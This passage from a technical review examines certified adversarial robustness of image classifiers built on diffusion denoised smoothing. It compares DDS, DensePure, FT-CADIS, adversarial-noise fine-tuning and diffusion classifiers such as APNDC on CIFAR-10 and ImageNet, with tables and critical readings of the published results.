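Replacing BEiT with a classifier trained only on ImageNet lowers the certified ImageNet accuracy of DDS at radius 0.5 from 71% to 57%. The best noise-trained networks of 2022 that used no extra data also reach 57% at that radius, so the 14-point lead that made DDS notable disappears. DensePure keeps a 9-point lead with the Wide-ResNet, about twice the standard error, but needs 400 diffusion passes per noisy copy.

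Extra computation can partly replace extra data. With the Wide-ResNet, DensePure gains 8 to 13 points over DDS on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 13 on ImageNet at the three positive radii. Xiao and colleagues write that DensePure with a convolutional network beats DDS with a transformer in every case except clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. But in their ImageNet results, DDS with BEiT leads by 4 points at radius 0.25 and by 5 at 0.5.

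Besides the training data, the ImageNet swap also changes the classifier's size and input resolution. BEiT-large has 305 million parameters and Wide-ResNet-50-2 about 69 million. In *eval_certified_densepure.py*, BEiT receives denoised images enlarged to 512 × 512 pixels, while the Wide-ResNet receives them at 224 × 224.

The program may also accidentally put the Wide-ResNet at a disadvantage. It gives both ImageNet classifiers colour values from −1 to 1, which suits BEiT. But Wide-ResNet-50-2 comes from a public library whose convolutional networks normally take values standardised with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation, a range of about −2.1 to 2.6. The program defines those constants but never applies them, so the Wide-ResNet receives pictures with less than half the contrast of those it was trained on. If the published results came from this version of the program, they probably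 understate how well the defence works without extra data. The problem affects only ImageNet, because the CIFAR-10 branch standardises the colours for its Wide-ResNet.

### ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels without extra data

In 2024, Chen and colleagues compared DDS and DensePure with noise-trained networks. None of the defences used outside images. They reduced ImageNet pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, a size that suited the diffusion model in their own method. Nobody had published code for these defences at that size, so they retrained a ResNet-50 with each noise-training method, at its usual ImageNet settings, and gave the diffusion-based defences small convolutional classifiers. The table gives each defence's certified accuracy in percent on 512 test images, next to the published full-size results at radius 0.5.

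| Defence | Full size, r = 0.5 | 64 × 64, r = 0.25 | 64 × 64, r = 0.5 | 64 × 64, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.0 | 36.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| MACER | 57.0 | 35.7 | 27.1 | 15.6 |
| DDS | 71.1 | 37.5 | 30.7 | 24.6 |
| DensePure | 77.8 | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 |

At full size, DDS and DensePure led every noise-trained network in the earlier comparison by at least 14 points at radius 0.5. Here both are slightly behind Consistency at that radius, though the differences are within the sampling error of about 2 points. At radius 1.0, DensePure certifies 18.6% and the best noise-trained network, from SmoothAdv, certifies 17.0%, a lead of 1.6 points compared with 22 at full size. The advantage in clean accuracy is also gone. The DDS result at radius 0.25 has a clean accuracy of 41.1%, compared with 43.6% for Consistency and 46.3% for MACER.

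Some of this fall is due to image size, because the smaller pictures have a sixteenth as many pixels and are harder to recognise under noise. This affects noise-trained networks too, so their losses give a rough estimate of the effect of size. At radius 0.5, Consistency, MACER and plain noise augmentation lose 18 to 30 points, about 24 on average, while DDS loses 40. The 16-point difference is close to the 14 points that DDS lost when Xiao and colleagues replaced BEiT at full size, so the two experiments give reasonably similar estimates of the loss from replacing it.

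The same calculation doesn't work for DensePure, which loses 48 points at 64 × 64 but only 10 in the full-size swap, so something else in the set-up must have hurt it. Voting over reconstructions strengthens whichever label already leads, and with small images and a weaker classifier the leading label is often wrong. DensePure's clean accuracy of 37.7% is lower than DDS's, which fits this explanation.

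Resizing may have hurt both diffusion-based defences. Chen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 × 64 and then enlarged them to 256 × 256 before classification, which restored the size but not the detail. Even without noise, such images would differ from the training data of a classifier trained on sharp photographs, whereas the noise-trained networks were trained directly on small images. The experiment shows that a pretrained diffusion model doesn't automatically outperform noise training, but it doesn't separate how much of the lost lead came from the missing data, the smaller network or the coarser images.

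### Data, size and design

None of these swaps changes the training data alone. The two main ones differ in at least three other ways:

| | Parameters | Design | Input width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, extra data | 87 million | Transformer | 224 |
| CIFAR-10, benchmark only | 36 million | Convolutional | 32 |
| ImageNet, extra data | 305 million | Transformer | 512 |
| ImageNet, benchmark only | 69 million | Convolutional | 224 |

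On CIFAR-10, the Wide-ResNet catches up with the ViT at radii 0.75 and 1.0 after fine-tuning, with no new photographs and no change to its size, design or input width. Its differences from the ViT in these respects, and its lack of outside data, therefore don't prevent it from matching the ViT at those radii. Any of them could still explain the ViT's remaining lead in clean accuracy.

For ImageNet, large transformers trained without outside images provide useful evidence. *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification* (2023) pretrains a network to reconstruct clean ImageNet images from copies with added Gaussian noise and some patches hidden, then trains it to classify noisy images. The resulting classifier needs no separate denoiser at certification. The table compares the certified accuracy, in percent, of two of these networks with that of BEiT-large, both as used in DDS and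 as fine-tuned on noisy images by Zhang and colleagues.

| Classifier | Extra data | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-large in DDS | Yes | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| BEiT-large, noise-trained | Yes | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| ViT-B, noise-pretrained | No | 69.6 | 57.9 | 47.8 | 35.4 | 22.5 |
| ViT-L, noise-pretrained | No | 73.6 | 64.6 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 27.5 |

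ViT-L is a transformer like BEiT-large and has almost exactly as many parameters (304 million). Without any outside images, it beats both versions of BEiT at every radius, and by more than 9 points at radius 1.0 and above. Outside data are therefore not necessary to reach the level of DDS in 2022. Training on noise from the start seems to help more than pretraining on 14 million extra images and then briefly fine-tuning on noise, although the two training procedures differ in other ways too.

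Size has a clear effect, since ViT-L beats the 87-million-parameter ViT-B by 4 to 7 points after the same kind of pretraining. But size can't be the main reason ViT-B does well, because the Boosting ensemble has nearly as many parameters (78 million) and certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5, compared with 69.6% for ViT-B. Most of that difference must come from the transformer design, the pretraining task or both.

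These networks learned to handle noise directly, so they don't show how much outside data help a classifier that sees only denoised pictures. A cleaner test would put two versions of BEiT-large behind the same diffusion model, one pretrained on ImageNet's own images and one on ImageNet-21k. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues ran this test. Bao and colleagues trained both kinds of model in 2021, and their accuracies on ordinary images were only about 2 points apart. DDS lost 14 points at radius 0.5 when a Wide-ResNet replaced BEiT. Without the cleaner test, that loss is best read as a rough upper estimate of the data's contribution, because BEiT's size, design, input resolution and colour scaling probably also helped.

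## Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images

Fine-tuning on denoised images adapts a classifier to the differences between those images and its original training photographs. The benefit depends on which denoised images it trains on.

### The error left in a denoised image

A short calculation by Hedayatnia and colleagues in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* shows where the difference comes from. The diffusion model receives a faded image with noise ε and returns an estimate ε̂ of that noise. Substituting the faded image into the denoising formula gives

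x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α) · ε̂)/√α = x + √((1 − α)/α) · (ε − ε̂)

The denoised image x̂ is therefore the clean image plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. On the diffusion model's −1 to 1 scale, σ and the resulting error in the image both double, so the formula also holds on the 0–1 scale. At σ = 0.5, estimating a noise value of 0.6 as 0.5 shifts that colour value by 0.05.

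Statisticians call this a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the correct labels stay the same. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured it on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the distance between clean and denoised images grew steadily with σ, both in pixel values and on a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity. Training the diffusion model better cannot remove the shift entirely, because even an ideal one-pass denoiser blurs images somewhat.

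A defender could retrain the denoiser instead, but that takes more computation. Jeong and Shin did this for their Multiscale method, which took 32 GPU-days on ImageNet (the equivalent of one graphics card running for 32 days). Fine-tuning the classifier takes about a quarter of that, according to the most detailed accounting available.

Plain fine-tuning trains the classifier on all denoised copies alike. It added 6 to 10 points to the Wide-ResNet of Carlini and colleagues and about 3 to their ViT. Two later methods change which copies the classifier sees, one based on the view that some copies are too damaged to learn from and the other based on the concern that randomly drawn copies are too easy.

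### FT-CADIS: leaving out images that have lost their class

At high noise, a denoised picture of one animal can come out looking like another. Training a classifier to give such a picture its original label teaches it something false, according to Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. Their method, FT-CADIS, uses the classifier's own predictions to decide which copies to leave out. For each training image x with label y, it works as follows:

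1. Make M noisy copies and denoise each in one pass. M is 4 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.
2. Classify the denoised copies with the current network and keep those that get the label y. If none do, keep the copy with the highest score for y.
3. Compute the selective cross-entropy loss, which is the ordinary loss on the kept copies only: L₁ = (1/M) · Σ CE(F(x̂ᵢ), y).
4. If all M copies got the label y, also compute a masked adversarial loss. For each copy, search within a small distance τ for the image x′ whose prediction differs most from F̄, the average prediction over the M copies, and use the worst case: L₂ = max KL(F(x′), F̄).
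5. Update the classifier to reduce L₁ + λL₂, where λ sets the weight on robustness.

The search in step 4 starts from an image that the diffusion model has already cleaned, so its gradients pass only through the classifier.

The selection rule cannot distinguish a denoised image that no longer shows its class from one that is too blurry for the current classifier to recognise. Jang and colleagues therefore repeat the selection at every training step, since the classifier learns to recognise more images as it trains. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, selecting images only once, at the start of training, lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 32.4% to 27.3%.

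The other ablations show which parts of the method account for its certified accuracy. The table gives certified accuracies in percent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0.

| Training loss | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| All copies in L₁, masked L₂ | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| Selected copies in L₁, masked L₂ (FT-CADIS) | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |
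| Selected copies in L₁, L₂ on every image | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

Adding the adversarial loss to plain fine-tuning raises accuracy at radius 1.0 by 3.1 points. Dropping the damaged copies from the cross-entropy adds only 1.3 more and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points. The selection is essential to the adversarial loss, however. When that loss covers every image, accuracy falls to about 10% at all radii, the same as giving every CIFAR-10 image one label. This may be because L₂ compares predictions with each other and not with the true label, so a constant prediction makes it zero.

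The method raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on some hard images, because it concentrates training on images whose copies the classifier already labels correctly. At σ = 0.5, raising λ from 0.5 to 8 increases certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 22.8% to 28.5% and lowers clean accuracy from 75.7% to 68.6%. Using more copies per image has a similar effect.

#### Results on CIFAR-10

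Jang and colleagues used the same diffusion model as Carlini and colleagues and the same kind of ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so the comparison below isolates the effect of training fairly well. The figures are percentages on the full test set, at the best σ for each radius.

| ViT in DDS | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
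| Plain fine-tuning | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| FT-CADIS | 80.3 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 39.9 |

FT-CADIS gains 1.0 to 5.8 points over plain fine-tuning, mostly at the larger radii, but its clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 is 6.6 points lower. At radius 1.0 it ties at 39.8% with DRT, a 2021 ensemble of noise-trained networks that used no extra data. DRT leads at larger radii, with 36.0% against 31.6% at radius 1.25 and 30.4% against 24.2% at 1.5.

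The gain probably does not depend on outside images. Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment at σ = 0.5 with a ResNet-110, a convolutional network with 1.7 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the ViT.

| Classifier and training | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, DDS | 75.0 | 50.2 | 30.9 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-110, FT-CADIS | 68.8 | 53.9 | 38.3 | 23.4 |
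| ViT, FT-CADIS | 72.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 25.9 |

With FT-CADIS, the small network comes within 2 points of the ViT at radius 1.0. Jang and colleagues don't state the small network's training data, but its accuracy of 93.7% on ordinary images is typical of a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 alone. They also don't say whether they fine-tuned the network in the first row, but they probably did, because its clean accuracy of 75.0% is well above the 65.8% that Carlini and colleagues got from a much larger Wide-ResNet without fine-tuning.

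#### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet comparison is harder to interpret because the classifier changed along with the training. Jang and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 with 87 million parameters, while the DDS results come from BEiT-large, with 305 million. But the smaller network's developers pretrained it on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images that is more than 100 times as large as the dataset behind BEiT-large. They then fine-tuned it on a 12,000-class subset of ImageNet-21k and finally on ImageNet.

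| Defence | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, BEiT-large | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | n/a |
| FT-CADIS, ViT-B/16 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 39.4 | 30.7 |

(The FT-CADIS results at radius 1.5 on both benchmarks come from the detailed tables at σ = 1.0, which are slightly higher than the figures in the paper's summary.)

The paper's main result is the rise in certified accuracy from 29.5% to 39.4% at radius 2.0. Jang and colleagues give no certified accuracies for this ViT before fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much of the rise is due to FT-CADIS.

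They also write that FT-CADIS outperforms all existing methods at every radius. Their comparison omits DensePure, whose published results are 3 to 8 points higher at radii up to 2.0, though DensePure needs far more computation. It also omits the transformers pretrained to remove noise from ImageNet's own images. The ViT-L model of this type beats FT-CADIS by 2 to 7 points at radii up to 2.0 without any outside data. The ViT-B, the same size as the FT-CADIS classifier, is 2 to 4 points behind FT-CADIS at three radii and slightly ahead at 1.5.

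#### Updating one percent of the weights

On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues kept nearly all of the ViT's weights fixed by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that first became popular for language models. A layer that multiplies its input by a large matrix W₀ instead computes

h = W₀x + BAx

where training changes only the two thin matrices A and B. In this ViT, W₀ is 768 × 768 and has about 590,000 entries. With the rank of 4 that they chose, A and B have about 6,000 between them. They added such pairs to two matrices in each of the network's 12 attention layers and also trained the final classification layer, for a total of 0.9 million parameters, or about 1%. By this count, roughly five-sixths of those parameters belong to the ordinary classification layer.

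LoRA updates only 1% of the weights, but every training step still runs the full diffusion model and classifier, so it reduced training time only from 11.2 GPU-days to 8.4. Robustness was nearly the same. One CIFAR-10 run that updated all the weights took about 8 hours on four older GPUs.

After fine-tuning, only the diffusion model is strictly off-the-shelf. LoRA lets the defender store the changes separately from the public classifier, but they still alter the classifier's behaviour. Fine-tuning also gives up two conveniences of DDS. Jang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each σ, whereas DDS uses the same one at every noise level. They also acknowledge that their method cannot protect a commercial service whose weights are secret, although protecting such services was one of the original purposes of denoised smoothing.

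### Searching for the most misleading noise

Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that plain fine-tuning fails on the worst errors because random noise rarely produces them. Their method looks for noise that the diffusion model will misjudge in a way that misleads the classifier:

1. Draw random noise ε₀, add it to the training image, denoise the result and compute the classifier's loss.
2. Move every value of the noise by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss: ε₁ = ε₀ + η · sign(gradient of the loss).
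3. Repeat if desired. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they took a single step, with η = 0.1 and 0.05.
4. Add the altered noise to the original image, denoise it, and train the classifier on the result with the correct label.

The objective that Hedayatnia and colleagues present as new is very close to SmoothAdv. Changing the noise from ε to ε + Δ gives the noisy image x + σ(ε + Δ) = (x + σΔ) + σε. Attacking the noise is therefore the same as attacking the image with a perturbation of size σ‖Δ‖ and then adding the original noise. The method amounts to SmoothAdv with one noise sample and one attack step, applied to a denoiser and classifier together, with only the classifier being trained. With η = 0.1, the attack on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of about 5.5σ, which exceeds 3.2σ, the largest radius they could certify with the 10,000 noisy copies they used.

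This procedure does not filter out images that have lost their class. A small step limits the damage, and Hedayatnia and colleagues advise choosing η so that the image's content stays recognisable. The loss also uses the true label, so a constant prediction cannot minimise it. This may be why training did not collapse, whereas FT-CADIS did without its mask.

#### CIFAR-10, without outside images

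For CIFAR-10, the defence uses a ResNet-110 and the usual diffusion model trained on that dataset, so it needs no extra data. The figures are certified accuracies in percent on 500 test images, at the best σ for each radius.

| ResNet-110 in DDS | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 30.2 | 23.0 |
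| Adversarial noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 | 36.0 | 27.2 |

Plain fine-tuning provides most of the improvement, up to 21 points at radius 1.5. The search for misleading noise adds 4 to 6 points at every radius except 0.25, where it adds nothing. These gains are similar to those of FT-CADIS over plain fine-tuning, and here they do not require a classifier pretrained on outside images.

Hedayatnia and colleagues understate their result when they compare it with earlier work. They report that SmoothAdv is better at radii 0.25 and 0.5, but they quote the version trained with extra data and don't mark this in their table. Their method beats the version trained without extra data at all four radii up to 1.0. Compared with the best noise-trained network at each radius, it is 1.4 points behind at 0.25, about 2 points ahead at 0.5 and 0.75, and 6.8 points ahead at 1.0. Only the difference at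 1.0 is well outside the sampling error.

The absolute figures at large radii warrant some caution. Their plainly fine-tuned ResNet-110 certifies 42.8% at radius 1.0, whereas the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet of Carlini and colleagues, which has about 20 times as many parameters, certified 36.4% on the full test set. The gap is nearly three standard errors, so a longer or different fine-tuning schedule probably contributed. Comparing rows of the table is more reliable because all three used the same network.

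Their experiments on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, happen to show how much the results vary between training runs. They tested one version that limits the change in each noise value to 0.1 and another with no limit. With a single step of size 0.1, both versions should make the same change, yet their certified accuracies differ by up to 2.2 percentage points. This difference is as large as the improvement they report on MNIST at radius 1.25, but smaller than most of the gains on CIFAR-10.

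#### ImageNet, with outside images

On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues switched to BEiT-v2, a transformer with 87 million parameters, so this result relies on extra data. One public version of the model was also trained on ImageNet-21k. Even the version trained on ImageNet alone depends on outside images, because its tokenizer was trained to reproduce the features of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. They do not say which version they used.

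| BEiT-v2 in DDS | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 23 | 13 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| Adversarial noise | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

These percentages come from 100 images, so their standard errors are up to 5 points. The adversarial noise helps at all six radii, but these results aren't independent because they use the same images, and at σ = 1.0 plain fine-tuning was ahead at radius 0.5, by 62% to 60%. The gain of 10 to 16 points over an unchanged classifier is more convincing.

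In the middle row, plain fine-tuning alone raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 by 9 points, almost as much as the 9.9 points between DDS and FT-CADIS. Much of FT-CADIS's gain may therefore come from fine-tuning of any kind. Whether the gain would be as large for a classifier trained only on ImageNet is untested, because both methods started from networks that were also trained on outside images.

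Hedayatnia and colleagues also claim a record average certified radius on ImageNet, but their averages cannot follow the definition they state. At σ = 0.5 they report 1.367. With 10,000 copies, no image can have a radius above 1.60, and 79% of the images were classified correctly, so the average over all images can be at most 1.26. They appear to have averaged over only the correctly classified images, so their figure cannot be compared with the one for FT-CADIS.

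They give no training times. Each step needs a second pass through the diffusion model, and the attack also has to send gradients back through it, so an update takes considerably more computation than in plain fine-tuning. The diffusion model's weights stay unchanged, as in FT-CADIS, and the classifier again needs a separate version for each σ for the best results.

### One classifier for several noise levels

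Dual Randomized Smoothing suggests a way around that last requirement. After training the estimator that picks σ for each image, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a single classifier on images noised at the chosen level and then denoised, so that one network handles all the levels. At radius 0.5, this fine-tuning put the scheme ahead of the unchanged one by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on ImageNet. One round was usually enough, and retraining the estimator and the classifier in turn brought only marginal gains.

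The scheme can also use a different classifier at each noise level. Sun and colleagues combined the fine-tuned ViT of Carlini and colleagues at σ = 0.25 with a network they previously trained for large radii at σ = 1.0. This pair gave a better trade-off between accuracy and radius than using the unchanged ViT at both levels, and adding it required retraining only the estimator.

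## Using the diffusion model itself as the classifier

In diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS) and its successors, the main component trained on images from outside the benchmark is the separate classifier that follows the diffusion model. A class-conditional diffusion model can replace that classifier, because it learns what trucks or cats look like by learning to generate pictures of them. If the diffusion model was trained only on the benchmark, the whole defence consists of one off-the-shelf model and uses no extra data.

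### Classifying by denoising error

A class-conditional model usually removes noise a little better when the label it receives is right. A diffusion classifier tries every label and picks the one with the smallest error. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, give a procedure that amounts to the following:

1. Pick a noise level σₜ, draw Gaussian noise ε, and add σₜε to the image x.
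2. Run the model once for each label y to get an estimate of the clean image, h(x + σₜε, σₜ, y).
3. Record the squared distance between each estimate and x.
4. Repeat with other noise levels and fresh noise, and combine the errors for each label into a total L_y.
5. Return the label with the smallest total.

The total is closely related to the probability that the model assigns to the image. Diffusion training rests on an inequality called the evidence lower bound:

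log p(x|y) ≥ C − L_y, where L_y = Σₜ wₜ · E‖h(x + σₜε, σₜ, y) − x‖²

Here p(x|y) is the density of x among pictures of class y, the weights wₜ follow from the noise schedule, and C is nearly the same for all classes. Treating the bound as if it were exact gives each class a likelihood proportional to exp(−L_y). Bayes' theorem then turns the likelihoods into class probabilities. If all K classes are equally common, their prior probabilities cancel, leaving

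p(y|x) ≈ exp(−L_y) / [exp(−L₁) + … + exp(−L_K)]

As an example with three classes, suppose the weighted errors for one photograph are as follows.

| Label given to the model | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise | Total L_y | exp(−L_y) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.122 | 66% |
| Dog | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 0.055 | 30% |
| Truck | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.007 | 4% |

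The classifier predicts "cat". Medium noise separates cat from dog best in this example, and Li and colleagues found the same on a benchmark of pet breeds. With little noise, the model can remove the noise almost as well without the label, and with a lot of noise, too little of the picture remains to compare with the label.

A gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood doesn't affect the probabilities if it is the same for every class, because it cancels in the fraction. But if the bound for "dog" were looser than the bound for "cat" by more than 0.8, "dog" would be the more probable class and the classifier would still output "cat".

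Bayes' theorem motivates the method but does not fully justify it, because the theoretical weights work badly in practice. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, Chen and colleagues measured 44.5% accuracy with the weights from the bound and 94.9% with the weights the model's developers had used in training.

### A certificate from smoothness, and its ceiling

Diffusion classifiers first looked robust in tests against attacks. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reported 75.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8/255, about 5 points above the best adversarially trained network. Its classifier first adjusts the image to make it more probable under the diffusion model. But in the same paper, a stronger attack cut the accuracy of an earlier diffusion-based defence from 71.3% to 44.5%.

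In 2024 Chen and colleagues supplied a proof. Each error in L_y is an average over Gaussian noise, so, like the vote share in randomized smoothing, it cannot change abruptly when the image moves a little. They bound the rate at which any class probability can change by

K = (1/2√2) · (√(2/π) + 2/√D) · (1/T) Σₜ wₜ/σₜ

where D is the number of colour values (3,072 on CIFAR-10) and T is the number of noise levels. This is a Lipschitz constant. For each unit of perturbation, an attacker can lower the top class's probability by at most K and raise the runner-up's by at most K, so the certified radius is

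R = (pA − pB)/(2K)

In this formula, pA and pB are bounds on the two class probabilities, not on shares of votes. Their difference cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2K), which Chen and colleagues calculate as 0.39. An image with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.05 would get a radius of 0.33. Unlike a Lipschitz network's certificate, this one requires sampling, because nobody can compute the averages over noise exactly.

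The ceiling is low because the formula assumes the steepest possible slope along the attacker's entire path. A probability near 0 or 1 has little room to change, so its slope must flatten there. Ordinary smoothing accounts for this flattening through Φ⁻¹. If it used a single worst-case slope instead, its radius at σ = 1.0 could not exceed 1.25, however many noisy copies the defender drew.

With the original weights, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.0002. Low noise levels contribute most to K, the bound on the slope, because σₜ is in the denominator. Equal weights therefore raised the average to 0.009, and ignoring every noise level up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156. Chen and colleagues warn that ignoring low noise levels may reduce the classifier's real robustness while improving its provable robustness, because the model then sees only very noisy images. They also searched for the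 steepest slope on CIFAR-10 test images and found none above 0.02. A search can miss steeper slopes, but K is about 1.3, so the bound is probably very loose.

### Two classifiers for noisy images

Randomized smoothing gives larger certified radii, but its base classifier has to label noisy copies of the image. An ordinary diffusion classifier is unsuitable because it compares each denoised estimate with its input. If the input is noisy, a perfect reconstruction of the clean image counts as an error.

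Chen and colleagues solve this by working out how probable the noisy copy itself is under each class. Their Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (EPNDC) takes x_τ, a copy with smoothing noise σ_τ, and adds more noise to get xₜ at a higher level σₜ. It then makes two predictions of the image at a noise level slightly below σₜ. The first comes from an exact formula that combines x_τ and xₜ, and the second from the model's estimate under label y. The squared difference between the two predictions is the error for that label.

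The algebra simplifies. Apart from a weight, the error is the squared distance between the model's estimate h(xₜ, σₜ, y) and the target

z = (σₜ²x_τ − σ_τ²xₜ)/(σₜ² − σ_τ²)

When σ_τ = 0, the target is the clean image and the method becomes the ordinary diffusion classifier. Otherwise, z is the clean image plus noise that is always somewhat stronger than σ_τ.

Suppose noise at σ_τ = 0.25 changes a colour value from 0.70 to 0.90. More noise, bringing the total to σₜ = 0.5, raises it to 1.20. The target is then (0.25 × 0.90 − 0.0625 × 1.20)/0.1875 = 0.80. If the model estimates 0.72 under "cat" and 0.80 under "dog", then "dog" has the smaller error at this value even though "cat" is closer to the true 0.70. These chance effects partly cancel across thousands of colour values, but they make the comparison between classes less reliable.

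The Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (APNDC) uses a better target. It first denoises x_τ once without a label, then compares that result with the estimates under each label:

L_y = Σₜ wₜ‖h(x_τ, σ_τ) − h(xₜ, σₜ, y)‖²

If the denoised value in the example is 0.73, "cat" now has an error of 0.01 and "dog" has an error of 0.07, so the classifier picks "cat". Chen and colleagues describe APNDC as an ensemble of EPNDCs. Their derivation averages EPNDC's bound over many versions of the noisy copy, each made by denoising the copy and adding fresh noise. The averaging removes most of the noise from the target and takes only one extra pass through the network.

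The weights are also less of a problem for APNDC, because its error has the same form as the loss in diffusion training. Chen and colleagues could not derive the best weights for EPNDC. At σ = 0.25, EPNDC's accuracy was 67.5% with the theoretical weights and 82.8% when they dropped all noise levels up to 1.

Their CIFAR-10 results compare both methods with a simpler baseline, which denoises the copy and then classifies it with an ordinary diffusion classifier. The figures are percentages, and the clean accuracies are for the classifiers used at radius 0.25.

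| Method | Noise levels per class | Clean | r = 0.25 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise, then classify | n/a | 87.5 | 68.8 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| EPNDC | 100 | 89.1 | 77.4 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| APNDC | 100 | 89.5 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
| APNDC | 1,000 | 91.2 | 82.2 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

APNDC significantly surpasses the baseline, as Chen and colleagues say of the methods they derived from theory, but EPNDC falls behind it at the two larger radii. Certifying a large radius requires nearly unanimous votes, so a noisy target should do the most damage there.

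A loose bound or a poor choice of weights can cost votes, but it cannot invalidate the smoothing certificate.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet images

APNDC's main results, given in percent, use one public diffusion model per benchmark and no extra data. The CIFAR-10 model has 55 million parameters. Each clean accuracy is for the same classifier as the certified accuracy above it.

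| | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, certified | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, certified | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, clean | 54.4 | 54.4 | 43.5 | 43.5 |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, APNDC is 10 points ahead of the best noise-trained network without extra data, and 6 points ahead of DensePure, which used extra data. At radius 1.0, DRT, the ensemble from 2021, reaches 39.8%, slightly ahead of APNDC. In 2025 Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 46.6% at that radius by fine-tuning a small classifier on misleading noise, also without extra data. On the small ImageNet images, APNDC's lead over the best competing method instead grows, reaching 14 points at radius 1.0.

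Each benchmark's results come from 512 test images, so the standard error is about 2 points. The differences at the larger CIFAR-10 radii are within that range, but the leads at 0.25 and 0.5 exceed it.

Chen and colleagues also drew fewer noisy copies than their rivals, so APNDC's true certified accuracy is probably higher than the table shows. They used 10,000 per image on CIFAR-10, where most other work uses 100,000, and 1,000 on ImageNet, where 10,000 is usual. With 1,000 copies and σ = 0.25, no certified radius can exceed 0.62, so the ImageNet results at radii 0.75 and 1.0 come from a classifier that uses more noise and is less accurate. Even at radius 0.5, an image can be certified only if at most about 0.9% of its copies are misclassified, compared with 1.8% when 10,000 are drawn.

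### Shared noise and the sift-and-refine search

A diffusion classifier runs the network once for each combination of class and noise level, so labelling one noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image with 1,000 noise levels takes 10,000 passes. Chen and colleagues report a billion passes to certify one image, but their settings give 100 million (10,000 noisy copies × 1,000 noise levels × 10 classes). Using 100 noise levels reduces the total to 10 million and lowers certified accuracy by 1.5 to 4 points at the radii in the comparison above.

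Two techniques make this reduction possible. The first uses the same random noise for every class. The denoising error depends heavily on the noise draw, but the difference in error between two classes depends on it much less. In the three-class example, an easy draw might give medium-noise errors of 0.8 for cat and 1.3 for dog, and a hard draw 1.6 and 2.1. Cat's error is lower by 0.5 both times. If cat got the hard draw and dog the easy one, dog's error would be lower by 0.3.

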